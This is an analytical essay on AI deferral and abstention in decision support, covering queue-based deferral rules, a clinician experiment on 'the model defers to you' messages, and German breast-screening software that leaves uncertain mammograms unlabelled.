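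Most deferral rules assign a fixed penalty to each human review. In content moderation, the penalty should depend on how many posts are already waiting, because each new one delays those behind it, and a harmful post can keep doing harm while it waits. Suppose one post arrives every minute and the reviewers finish one every two minutes. If the software sends them everything, the queue grows by 30 posts an hour, and the reviewers soon reach posts only after people have stopped reading them. If it sends nothing, the reviewers have no work and the software's mistakes go uncorrected. A fixed confidence threshold can cause either problem, because the number of posts and reviewers changes through the day.

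Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post for review only when

*β* × *r* × *l* ≥ *Q*

Here *r* is the expected harm per hour if the software's decision stands, *l* is the number of hours the post will attract readers, and *Q* is the number of similar posts already waiting. The designer sets *β*, which converts harm into places in the queue. Suppose *β* is 0.1, a post lasts 100 hours, and a wrong decision causes one unit of harm per hour. If the post is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, *r* is 0.5 and the left side is 5, so the software sends it for review unless more than five similar posts are waiting. If the post is 95% likely to be harmful, the software removes it, *r* is only 0.05, and the left side is 0.5, so the software sends it for review only if no similar post is waiting.

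Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a similar rule for language models that pass questions to experts. It works like Chow's rule with an abstention cost that rises with the queue. In their experiments a wrong answer costs 1, an expert review costs 0.25, and each question in the queue costs 0.03 per round. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round. If *n* questions are already waiting, a new one can expect to wait (*n* + 0.65) / 0.35 rounds. For the last question of the day, the system should therefore defer when the model's chance of being right is below

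1 − 0.25 − 0.03 × (*n* + 0.65) / 0.35

| Questions already waiting | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 6 | 18% |

Earlier in the day the threshold never exceeds 69%, because a deferral can also delay later questions. With six questions waiting, the system gives the user an answer that is probably wrong, because another review would do more harm than the likely error.

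A queue can also grow because the model has got worse. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) analyses a system whose model sometimes becomes less reliable, for instance when the cases it receives change. If the added risk of error outweighs the added delay, the system should then send more cases to people, so reviewers have the most work when the model is least reliable.

They also prove that no rule can help beyond a certain limit. Suppose a service handles 1,000 cases a day, and its safety standard requires people to check 100 of them when the model works well and 300 when it doesn't. If the model works badly a quarter of the time, people must check 150 cases a day on average. A team that can check 140 copes easily on most days, but over the long run its queue will grow without end unless the service adds reviewers, takes fewer cases, or breaks its own standard.

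### Learning only from the cases that people see

Moderators' decisions also serve as training data, so a deferral rule determines which data the system gets. Lykouris and Weng construct an example in which text posts always have the longer queue, so reviewers never reach the videos. With no reviewed videos to learn from, the software leaves every video online, although 95% are harmful. They solve this by reserving one priority place in the queue for a post the system would learn the most from.

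Saketos and colleagues address the same problem by using an estimate of the model's accuracy that is lower than its record until enough expert answers have come in. The system defers more at first and less as evidence accumulates. If the estimate relied on a few early successes instead, the system could stop deferring that kind of question, and the error might never be detected.

They tested this on medical exam questions, among others, with two small language models. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence score. Even when all 20 agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A rule that treated this score as the probability of being right incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the learning system. *LLM Performance Predictors*, a 2026 moderation study, addresses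 the weak confidence score by training a second model to estimate from a language model's output when a human should take over.

These queueing models assume that reviewers are always right, so they may overstate the benefit of deferring a case to a person. Participants in the Serengeti experiment were right on about 60% of the images they received. If reviewers also make more mistakes as the queue lengthens, the threshold should fall faster than the table shows. A hospital that adopted such a rule would have to accept that a radiologist might read one patient's scan on a quiet morning, while software alone decided an identical scan when the list was full.

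## Clinicians told that the model defers to them

The model in Bondi and colleagues' wildlife experiment had one question to answer about each image, so it either gave advice or abstained. A patient can have several conditions, and a clinical model can abstain on one while advising on the others. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested this kind of partial abstention with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

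The cases came from 45 patients with acute respiratory failure at one academic hospital. As in the group's 2023 trial, the clinicians rated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) each were to be a cause, here on a scale from 0 to 100. They also chose treatments, and the researchers counted antibiotics as right for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics (drugs that clear excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

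Each clinician read three cases without a model and then six with one. Three of those six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked for withholding. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction, including the marked ones, and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the marked ones.

### A nearly ideal filter

Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses, which at least four physicians had established by reviewing each patient's records, to decide which predictions to withhold. Their filter withheld every wrong prediction. A real abstention rule has to estimate which predictions are wrong without knowing the diagnoses. To imitate some of the resulting imperfection, they also had the filter withhold a few correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld.

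No hospital could expect a filter as good as the Michigan study's. The Serengeti model was right on 57.7% of the images it deferred, and Lechuga López and colleagues found that withholding uncertain predictions in intensive care could leave clinicians with a worse set of predictions. The Michigan study therefore tests only what clinicians do once the wrong predictions are gone, under conditions more favorable to abstention than those in practice.

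### Fewer unnecessary treatments, but as many missed ones

The table covers only the conditions that the filter marked for withholding. The first row shows how clinicians treated the same conditions when those patients were among their first three cases. False positives here are unnecessary treatments, and false negatives are missed treatments.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | False positives | False negatives |
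|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions led to both undertreatment and overtreatment. Clinicians who saw these predictions treated 59% of patients who had the condition and 55% of those who didn't, so their decisions hardly depended on whether the patient had it.

Abstention removed nearly all of the extra false positives but none of the extra false negatives. Patients who had the condition went untreated about as often after a neutral message as after an incorrectly low score.

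A simulation based on unaided decisions would not have shown this, because its rate of missed treatments after an abstention would have been 31% instead of 42%.

Abstention looks worse when compared with having no model than when compared with showing the wrong predictions. Among 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, 14 fewer would get an unnecessary treatment under abstention than if the wrong predictions were shown, and one more would go without a necessary treatment. Compared with having no model, abstention would leave 11 more patients without a necessary treatment and give one more an unnecessary one.

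Jabbour and colleagues argue that hospitals should not adopt abstention as a default safety mechanism, because undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment in respiratory failure. This is a good reason not to assume that clinicians who see a deferral will decide as they would have without the software. But it doesn't justify showing them the wrong predictions, which led to just as much undertreatment and much more overtreatment.

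Error rates of 41% and 42% imply an accuracy of 58% or 59% after abstention, but the table gives 55%. This is probably because each figure comes from a separate statistical model, which adjusts for differences between patients, conditions and clinicians. Differences of a few percentage points should not be given much weight.

### A milder result for diagnosis

The researchers registered diagnostic accuracy as their primary outcome before they collected data. The latest version of the paper focuses on treatment, because treatment is what ultimately affects patients, and puts diagnosis in an appendix. The first version, from August 2025, gave diagnosis more prominence. In its figures for the same set of conditions, a rating of 50 or more counts as a diagnosis.

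| What clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 66% | 27% | 39% |
| Wrong predictions | 56% | 43% | 44% |
| "The model defers to you" | 64% | 21% | 46% |

With abstention, accuracy, the primary outcome, returned almost to its level without a model, which is roughly what designers of abstention hope for. Clinicians missed more diagnoses, but the increase was not statistically significant in either version of the paper.

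The finding that abstention leads to undertreatment therefore rests on an outcome that the researchers had not registered as the main one. This weakens the finding, because a study with several outcomes has several chances to produce a significant result. But missed diagnoses rose too, by 7 points compared with 11 for missed treatments, so both outcomes moved in the same direction.

Clinicians also had good reasons to treat patients they had not diagnosed with the condition. In the first version's figures, clinicians without a model treated 38% of patients who did not have the condition, but gave only 27% of them a rating of 50 or more. A doctor who puts the chance of pneumonia at 35% may sensibly start antibiotics because waiting is risky. The study counts that as an error if the patient does not have pneumonia.

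Treatment accuracy changed little between versions, from 64%, 53% and 58% in the first to 62%, 50% and 55% in the latest. The later analysis allowed for differences between the three conditions, which may explain the change. The interpretation changed more. Jabbour and colleagues first described accuracy as recovering when the model abstained, but in the latest version they conclude that abstention only partly mitigates the harm.

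### Profession, experience with AI and perceived difficulty

The researchers also compared groups of clinicians, though they had too few participants to test most of these differences. Wrong predictions seem to have lowered diagnostic accuracy more among the 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants (from 72% to 51%) than among the 191 physicians (from 65% to 59%). One possible explanation is that nurse practitioners and physician assistants usually work under a physician's supervision, so they are more used to accepting someone else's diagnosis.

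The two groups looked more alike after the model abstained. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants missed 42% of diagnoses, compared with 32% without a model, and physicians missed 48%, compared with 41%. Physicians' longer training did not clearly protect them, but the intervals are very wide. For the smaller group without a model, the 95% interval runs from 18% to 50%.

In the latest version, the rise in missed treatments was concentrated among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice. Of the 259 clinicians, 78 said they had used it. The difference does not show that experience with AI teaches clinicians how to respond to a deferral, because the 78 were not randomly selected. They may work in different hospitals or be more interested in software, and using some other AI tool may not have taught them what "defers" means.

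Clinicians also rated cases as harder when the model abstained. On a four-point scale, the average rating was 1.17 without a model, 1.20 with wrong predictions and 1.27 with abstention. The difference is small, but it suggests that clinicians took the abstention message as information about the patient, even though the researchers had told them to make their own assessment.

### Whether clinicians took the message to mean "no disease"

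The most obvious explanation is that clinicians read a missing score as a negative prediction. If so, they should have missed more conditions and made fewer false positives than clinicians without a model.

When the model abstained, clinicians seem to have demanded more evidence before diagnosing the condition. Without a model, they diagnosed it in 61% of patients who had it and 27% of those who didn't, a gap of 34 points. After an abstention, they diagnosed it in 54% and 21%, a gap of 33 points. False negatives therefore rose and false positives fell, but clinicians were about as good as before at telling the two groups apart.

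Greater strictness alone can't explain the treatment results, however. False negatives rose, but false positives stayed at about 40%, so the gap between the two kinds of patient shrank from 29 to 17 percentage points. Either the message also made clinicians worse at telling the two apart when deciding on treatment, or some of the difference is chance.

In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) use the term "AI Omission Trust" for the tendency to treat a tool's silence as reassurance. They expect this tendency to grow as clinicians come to trust the tool. They argue that the resulting harm is hard to trace because the record shows that a doctor missed a diagnosis, but not that software played a part. The paper is conceptual and contains no data.

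The best evidence for the tendency comes from Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 mammography experiment, in which readers with detection software found fewer cancers than readers without it. Those with the software found only 52% of the cancers on average, although the researchers had told them to examine the films as usual before looking at the software's marks.

By contrast, *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* concludes that missing software marks did not mislead readers, who recalled 29 women whose cancers the software had left unmarked. But that count leaves out the unmarked cancers that readers missed. To judge whether the software misled anyone, one would need to know how many of the unmarked cancers the same readers would have caught without it.

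Most mammograms are clear, so a reader has some reason to be reassured by an unmarked one. Clinicians have no such reason when they are told that the model defers to them. In the Michigan study, always giving the more common answer when the model's prediction was withheld would have been right only 53.5% of the time, so the patient had the condition in about half of these cases. The rates were far lower in the hospital records that the researchers used to set the model's thresholds, where 31% of patients had pneumonia, 22% had heart failure and 8% had COPD.

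The same would often be true of a rule that abstains when the model is uncertain. Suppose that 8% of patients have a condition and the model abstains whenever its estimated risk is between 30% and 70%. If its estimates are accurate, every patient it abstains on is at least three times as likely as average to have the condition, so a clinician would be wrong to take the abstention as reassurance.

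### Competition from the visible scores

Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that people judge a diagnosis to be more likely when it comes to mind easily, and that seeing a score for a diagnosis brings it to mind. If the tool shows a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure, the clinician has a sufficient explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking for a second one.

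This could explain why deferral did no such harm in the wildlife experiment, where the screen showed no other answer that could draw attention. In the Michigan study, every patient with a withheld score also had at least one visible score.

The two explanations imply different patterns of undertreatment. If clinicians take the message to mean "no disease", they should undertreat the withheld condition whatever the other scores show. If they overlook it in favor of the visible diagnoses, they should undertreat it mainly when another condition has a high score. When both visible scores are low, the patient's breathlessness still needs an explanation, so the withheld condition should look more likely. The filter marked predictions for only 23 of the 45 patients, which is probably too few to compare the two situations reliably. A larger study could also hide all three scores from one group of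 clinicians and test whether the undertreatment disappears.

The first version of the paper offered a third explanation, based on the difficulty ratings. Clinicians who think a case is hard may switch from quick, intuitive judgement to slow analysis, which some research has linked to more diagnostic errors. But Bondi and colleagues used perceived difficulty to explain why people did better after a deferral notice. There is also little sign of extra deliberation in Michigan. The median time for the whole survey was 19 minutes in one group and 20 in the other, though this is a crude measure because the model abstained on only three of the nine cases.

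### How far the result can be trusted

Treatment accuracy was lower with wrong predictions than without a model, and the difference is highly significant (p < 0.001), although the confidence intervals are wide and overlap (36% to 65% with wrong predictions, 47% to 75% without a model). Each row of the treatment table is based on roughly 400 readings of only 23 patients, so much of each interval's width probably comes from uncertainty about how hard those patients were. That uncertainty mostly cancels out in the comparison, because clinicians in all three conditions of the experiment saw the same patients. The comparison is therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves, which could be quite different for another hospital's patients.

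The order of the cases is a more serious weakness. Everyone read the cases without a model first, so anything that changes over a 20-minute survey could affect the comparison between those cases and the later ones. Missed treatments rose by 10 points among clinicians who saw wrong predictions and by 11 among those who saw the message. If clinicians got tired and ticked fewer boxes in the later cases, both figures would rise even if nobody misunderstood the message.

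Fatigue probably isn't the whole explanation. When the model showed a correct prediction for a condition, clinicians missed fewer treatments in the later cases than in the early ones, although the predictions would have helped them. Fatigue also doesn't bias the comparison between the two groups with a model, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. A third group that read all nine cases without a model would show how much of the rise comes from the message.

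The experiment also included abstentions in three of its six cases, all within a few minutes. On a ward where the tool abstains once a day, clinicians might notice the message more and stop to think, or they might forget what it means.

The consequences of a missed treatment are also hard to judge from a survey. A clinician on a ward can order another test, ask a colleague or see the next morning that the patient has not improved, so in practice some of the undertreatment in the study would have been a delay of hours. Such a delay can still be dangerous in respiratory failure. The clinicians were also not treating real patients, and about 90% of them worked in academic hospitals.

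### Predictions that stay on the screen

In the Michigan study, abstention seems to have made little difference to how clinicians used the advice they still got. On the conditions that the model got right, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 77% of the time without the model, 81% when it showed all its predictions and 83% when it abstained on the wrong ones. These figures come from the first version of the paper.

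Clinicians and the model tended to struggle with the same conditions. Without help, clinicians correctly diagnosed 80% of the conditions when the model was right and 66% when it was wrong. When the model abstains, clinicians are therefore left to make the decisions on which they were already less accurate.

Whether a selective tool causes more missed treatments than having no tool depends on how often it abstains. Correct predictions reduced missed treatments from 29% to 22%, a gain of 7 points, and abstentions raised them from 31% to 42%, a loss of 11. Let *d* be the share of patients' actual conditions on which the tool abstains. The gain and the loss cancel out when

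(1 − *d*) × 7 = *d* × 11

which gives *d* = 7/18, or about 39%. This is only a rough guide, because the 7-point gain was not statistically significant and the two differences come from different versions of the analysis. It also assumes a filter that catches every wrong prediction. Sadib and colleagues' thyroid model, which abstained on whole images, did so for 63% of the images from an unfamiliar collection.

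A less accurate filter would withhold many more correct predictions, causing harm that the study could not measure well. If the deferral message adds 11 percentage points to the usual 29% rate of missed treatment for those conditions, 40% of the patients would go untreated, compared with 22% if the tool had shown its prediction.

Abstention would also leave some wrong predictions on the screen, and clinicians may be less suspicious of a score that has passed a filter. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied this change in attitude with 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised some participants every time. For the others, it showed "No advice available." on two decisions chosen at random. Everyone then got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often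 people switched to the recommended option.

| Participants' view of their own expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower | 73.4% | 68.1% |

People who considered themselves experts followed more advice after the AI had sometimes abstained. People less confident in their expertise followed slightly less, but the decrease was not significant. Wolczynski and colleagues think abstention spares self-described experts the effort of repeatedly weighing a recommendation against their own view.

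Another explanation is that constant advice annoyed participants. On two decisions where the selective AI could have stayed silent, the other AI always recommended a good option different from the one the participant had chosen. Someone who has just picked a sensible credit card may well start to ignore the advice when told to take an equally sensible one. So the experiment may show the harm of pointless advice as much as the benefit of abstention.

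This effect might help confident professionals who ignore good advice, like the German dermatologists. But the finance AI was never wrong, and neither were the scores that the selective tool in Michigan left visible, so nobody in either experiment had to catch an error that the filter had missed.

### Wording, training and display

Before using the tool, clinicians in the Michigan study saw an example with a street photograph and answered one question about what a deferral meant. They had to pick the correct one of three answers to continue, so someone who guessed wrong could presumably try again. The correct answer was that the model was making no prediction either way, but the answer didn't include a reason.

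The finance experiment suggests that people need more preparation than this. Wolczynski and colleagues tested successive versions of their instructions on 360 people until most understood them. In the main experiment, they still excluded 145 of 600 recruits for failing a comprehension check, an attention check or a bot test.

A simple improvement would be to show the explanation with each abstention, for example "No prediction for heart failure. Heart failure has not been ruled out." The Michigan clinicians could go back to the instructions, but they saw only the short message when they made their decision. A hospital could also calculate from past cases how often patients have the condition when the tool abstains, and display that figure. A message such as "About half of these patients have heart failure" would be hard to mistake for reassurance. However, clinicians might treat the figure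 as a prediction about the individual patient, and the hospital would need to update it as its patients changed.

Making clinicians consider the condition is unlikely to be enough. The survey already required them to rate each of the three conditions separately, including the one on which the model had abstained. Karraz and Shahin argue that such requirements cannot prevent misplaced trust in silence, because there is no point at which to intervene when a model is silent. An explicit deferral does provide one, but clinicians in Michigan still missed more treatments.

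If the visible scores are the problem, the tool could abstain on the whole patient whenever it abstains on one condition, but this would usually lose more accuracy than it regained. In the first version's figures, a correct visible score raised treatment accuracy by 6 points, and an abstention lowered it by 6. When the tool withholds one score of three, hiding the other two would lose 6 points on each of those two conditions and regain at most 6 on the third. Abstaining on the whole patient could help when the tool would have withheld two of the three scores, or when a missed treatment is much more harmful than an unnecessary one.

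Clinicians could also enter their own ratings before the tool shows anything. If a doctor rates heart failure at 60, then lowers the rating to 40 after seeing that the model defers, they have changed their mind without new evidence about the patient, and the software could ask the doctor for a reason. Entering a rating first did little to protect the radiologists in Milan from wrong advice, and nobody has shown that it works better against a deferral. But it would at least record what each clinician thought before the message appeared, which the Michigan study did not do.

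## Breast screening in Germany with no label on uncertain cases

The tool in the Michigan study displayed a message whenever it abstained, and clinicians may have inferred more from the message than it contained. Software in the German breast screening programme abstains without a message. It labels an examination only when it is confident, and radiologists read the rest as they would without it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study of this software, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study's 119 radiologists were making decisions about real patients, which is rare in research on abstention.

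The programme screens women aged 50 to 69 who have no symptoms. Two radiologists independently read each woman's four images. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the woman is recalled for further tests such as an ultrasound.

### One examination on three paths

The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, gives each examination a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). Two thresholds divide the scores into three ranges, and the range determines what the radiologist sees.

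If a woman's score is low, the word "normal" appears beside her examination in the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist can open it from a tab that shows only normal-tagged examinations, one after another. The radiologist still has to read it and can send it to the consensus conference.

If her score is in the middle, the software shows nothing, and the radiologist reads the images as usual.

If her score is high, the examination at first looks the same as one with a middle-range score. If the radiologist calls it suspicious, no warning appears. If the radiologist calls it unsuspicious, an alert marks the region the software flagged as suspicious, and the radiologist must accept or reject the suggestion. Vara calls this feature the safety net.

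The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and gave 1.5% a score high enough for a warning, which left about 42% with no label. Like CoDoC, it leaves examinations with middle scores to people, but in PRAIM radiologists also read those with low and high scores, so the study tested selective prediction rather than partial automation.

### The simulation behind the design

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed this design in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* and tested it on past German mammograms. The table shows results from two sites that supplied no training data. The researchers set the lower threshold so that a chosen share of cancers would score above it and not be tagged "normal". The upper threshold is the same in all four rows with labels.

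| Share of cancers meant to escape the "normal" tag | Tagged normal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| 97% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| One radiologist, no software | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |

When the software had to judge every examination, its sensitivity was 84.6% and its specificity 91.3%, both worse than a single radiologist's. It helped only because it could leave examinations with middle scores unlabelled. A stricter threshold for "normal" catches more cancers but lowers specificity, because radiologists read more examinations and raise false alarms on some of them.

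These sensitivities are shares of the cancers that double reading had found. Cancers that both radiologists had missed were not in the data.

In their simulation, Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every label, right or wrong, and read unlabelled examinations as usual. They point out that radiologists would do better than simulated if they corrected some of the wrong labels. But rejecting correct warnings would make the results worse, and radiologists in PRAIM rejected more than half of the warnings they saw.

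### More cancers, and about as many recalls

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never become invasive, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. The detection rate for ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. For invasive cancers it rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which was not statistically significant.

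The warnings probably produced most of the gain. In the group read with the software, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for a warning. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077. Of these women, 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the group, close to the whole difference of 1.0 per 1,000 between the groups. Some of the 204 cancers might have been found without the warnings, because one suspicious reading is enough for a consensus conference and the other radiologist might have caught them. Eisemann and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that all 204 would have been missed.

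The warning data also show what the radiologist thought before seeing the advice, which is unusual in clinical data. In 873 cases, a radiologist first called an examination unsuspicious, then accepted the warning, and no cancer was found. Radiologists therefore followed at least 43% of the wrong warnings (873 of 2,029, counting every rejected warning as wrong). This is overreliance by Schemmer and colleagues' definition, and the rate is higher than the 34% in Milan for wrong advice given after the radiologist's own reading.

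Accepting a warning was still reasonable. About one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 160 for screening as a whole, and accepting one only meant that colleagues would discuss the case. The consensus conference dismissed about half of the accepted warnings, and 337 women who were recalled because of a warning turned out not to have cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct.

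### Radiologists who chose when to use the software

PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer, and in 59% of AI-supported examinations only one reader did.

Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before choosing which viewer to use. Some read all the normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to the other viewer for the rest, partly because the other viewer had better zoom and made it easier to share annotations at the consensus conference. This moved healthy women into the AI group and women with cancer into the control group. The researchers learned of the habit while they were still collecting data and had to change their analysis plan.

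They dealt with it by weighting the examinations. For each set of readers and each kind of tag, they estimated the probability *p* that the examination would be read with the software. They gave each examination read with the software a weight of 1 − *p* and each one read without it a weight of *p*. If two radiologists use the software for 90 of every 100 normal-tagged examinations, those 90 have a weight of 0.1 each and the other 10 have a weight of 0.9 each, so both groups have a total weight of 9. Radiologists who always or never use the software contribute almost nothing.

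| | With AI, unadjusted | Without AI, unadjusted | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The adjustment doubles the difference in cancers found and turns a 16% excess of recalls into a slight reduction. The radiologists' habit put more healthy women in the AI group, which explains the first change but not the second, because it should have lowered that group's recall rate. Recalls were probably higher in the AI group before adjustment because radiologists who recall more women also used the software more.

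To check the method, Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for each radiologist individually, which gave a 19.0% increase in detection. Adding age, breast density and screening round left the increase at 17.6%. They also replaced the software with a placebo in the analysis, which should produce no effect, and got a difference of 0.8%. They take this to mean that no bias remained, but the interval for the placebo runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias more than half as large as the main result could have gone unnoticed.

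Some authors were Vara employees, including the second author, Stefan Bunk, who is the company's chief technology officer, according to Vara's *PRAIM*. The University of Lübeck lists industry partnerships as the source of funding and describes PRAIM as a joint project with the software's developer. Vara also paid for the 2022 simulation and helped analyse its data. The PRAIM researchers have published their anonymised data and code, so others can test whether the result depends on their choices.

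### Signs of overreliance on the "normal" tag

A radiologist who trusts the tag too much would look only briefly at a normal-tagged examination and miss a cancer in it. Median reading times were consistent with this concern, at 16 seconds for normal-tagged examinations, 30 for unlabelled ones and 99 for those that scored high enough for a warning. But normal mammograms are easier to read, and saving time on easy cases is one purpose of the software. The researchers could measure times only in Vara's viewer, so nobody knows how long the same examinations would have taken without the tag.

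The number of cancers found is more informative. The software made the same predictions for women in both groups, so examinations tagged normal can be compared between them. The rates are calculated from the study's unadjusted counts.

| Normal-tagged examinations | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
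| Biopsies per 100,000 | 52.9 | 80.3 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 12.9 | 23.3 |

Radiologists found cancer in these examinations a little over half as often with the software as without it. The proportion was similar in Taib and colleagues' laboratory experiment on cancers the software had missed, but both studies had so few cancers that the match may be a coincidence.

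With only 45 cancers in total, the difference is on the edge of statistical significance. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. With three or four more cancers in the AI group, chance could easily have explained the gap.

The radiologists' choice of viewer is a bigger problem. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a normal-tagged examination had a reason to switch to the other viewer, where it was easier to annotate for colleagues. Even a few such switches would move cancers into the control group. The weighting doesn't solve this, because it accounts for the tag but not what the radiologist saw in the image.

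The other rows of the table also count against simple overreliance. If radiologists had simply accepted the normal tag, they would have sent fewer of the tagged examinations to the consensus conference, but they sent about as many as the control group and recalled slightly more. However, these radiologists recalled far more women in general. Among examinations without the tag, they recalled 9.2%, compared with 7.0% in the control group, an excess of 31%. With the tag, the excess was only 14%, so they may have relaxed somewhat when they saw "normal".

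Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may exploit automation bias usefully by discouraging radiologists from recalling healthy women. The same bias would also discourage them from recalling the few tagged women who have cancer.

Radiologists with the software found 20 cancers in examinations tagged normal. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36. Even on the worst interpretation, this loss of about 16 cancers is small compared with the 204 they found after a warning.

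### What radiologists did when the software was silent

In the Michigan study, clinicians missed more treatments when the model abstained than when they had no model. The nearest equivalent in PRAIM would be radiologists missing more cancers in examinations without a "normal" tag.

Radiologists do not seem to have paid less attention to these examinations. Those with the software found 15.7 cancers per 1,000, and those without it found 12.5. Leaving out all 204 cancers credited to warnings, the rate with the software is still 13.7. The comparison is unadjusted, and radiologists who recall more women will also find more cancers, so it cannot rule out a modest loss of attention, but it makes a loss as large as the one in Michigan unlikely.

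One reason may be that a missing label was less reassuring than the absence of an alert from older detection software. In PRAIM, the software labels clearly normal examinations, so a missing label means that it could not confidently classify the examination as normal. Cancer was more than twice as common in examinations without the label as in screening overall (14.2 and 6.2 per 1,000), so a missing label is, if anything, a reason to look harder. The software's output can reassure radiologists about these examinations only later, if they have called one unsuspicious and no warning appears.

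The task was also simpler, because radiologists had one question to answer about each woman and no other prediction on the screen could distract them. For most of the women in the AI group, a second radiologist read the images without the software.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

A detection rate leaves out the cancers that radiologists miss at screening. These appear later, either at the next screening or as interval cancers, which a woman or her doctor discovers before then. Interval cancers are therefore the best test of whether the "normal" tag does harm. They would also show whether the additional cancers found with the software mattered, and how many rejected warnings were right.

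Eisemann and colleagues planned to report this after two to three years of follow-up. The last women in the study were screened in February 2023, so the three years ended in February 2026, but no results seem to have been published by early December 2026. The University of Lübeck lists the project as completed in April 2025, with the original paper as its only publication.

The Swedish randomised trial MASAI did measure interval cancers. According to ecancer, AI software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also helped radiologists detect cancers. Among 105,934 women, the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with the software and 1.76 with ordinary double reading (HealthDay, 2026). The difference, roughly 82 cancers against 93, is good evidence that the software did no serious harm but weak evidence that it prevented interval cancers. Because the software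 labelled risk throughout, MASAI does not test the effect of leaving uncertain cases unlabelled.

MASAI could answer the question PRAIM left open about the "normal" tag. Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, says in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is running the software on the control group's mammograms. The team can then compare how radiologists read low-risk examinations with and without the software, in groups formed at random rather than by the radiologists' choices.

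### Leaving normal examinations unread

If a normal tag makes radiologists less attentive, one option is to stop having them read examinations with that tag. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found one cancer for about every 7,700 examinations tagged as normal. At two readings per examination and an average of 39 seconds per reading, that is about 170 hours of work per cancer. They also recalled 95 women for each one who had cancer.

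Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. The 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag would have been missed.

A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tried this kind of partial automation in a prospective trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). The trial applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. The first was standard double reading. In the second, examinations the software classed as low-risk counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

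| | Double reading | Partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Radiologists' workload | – | 63.6% lower |

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that recalls rose by 14.8%, too much to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. The two strategies were about equally efficient, with roughly seven additional recalls for each additional cancer found. The increases in detection and recalls came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, both stayed about the same.

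PRAIM's calculation predicted that recalls would fall by about as much as they rose in Spain. The difference could arise because the Spanish radiologists had the software's support in reading every remaining examination, while in PRAIM the software showed radiologists nothing on these examinations until they had made a judgement. But the two studies also used different software and thresholds, and neither tested this explanation.

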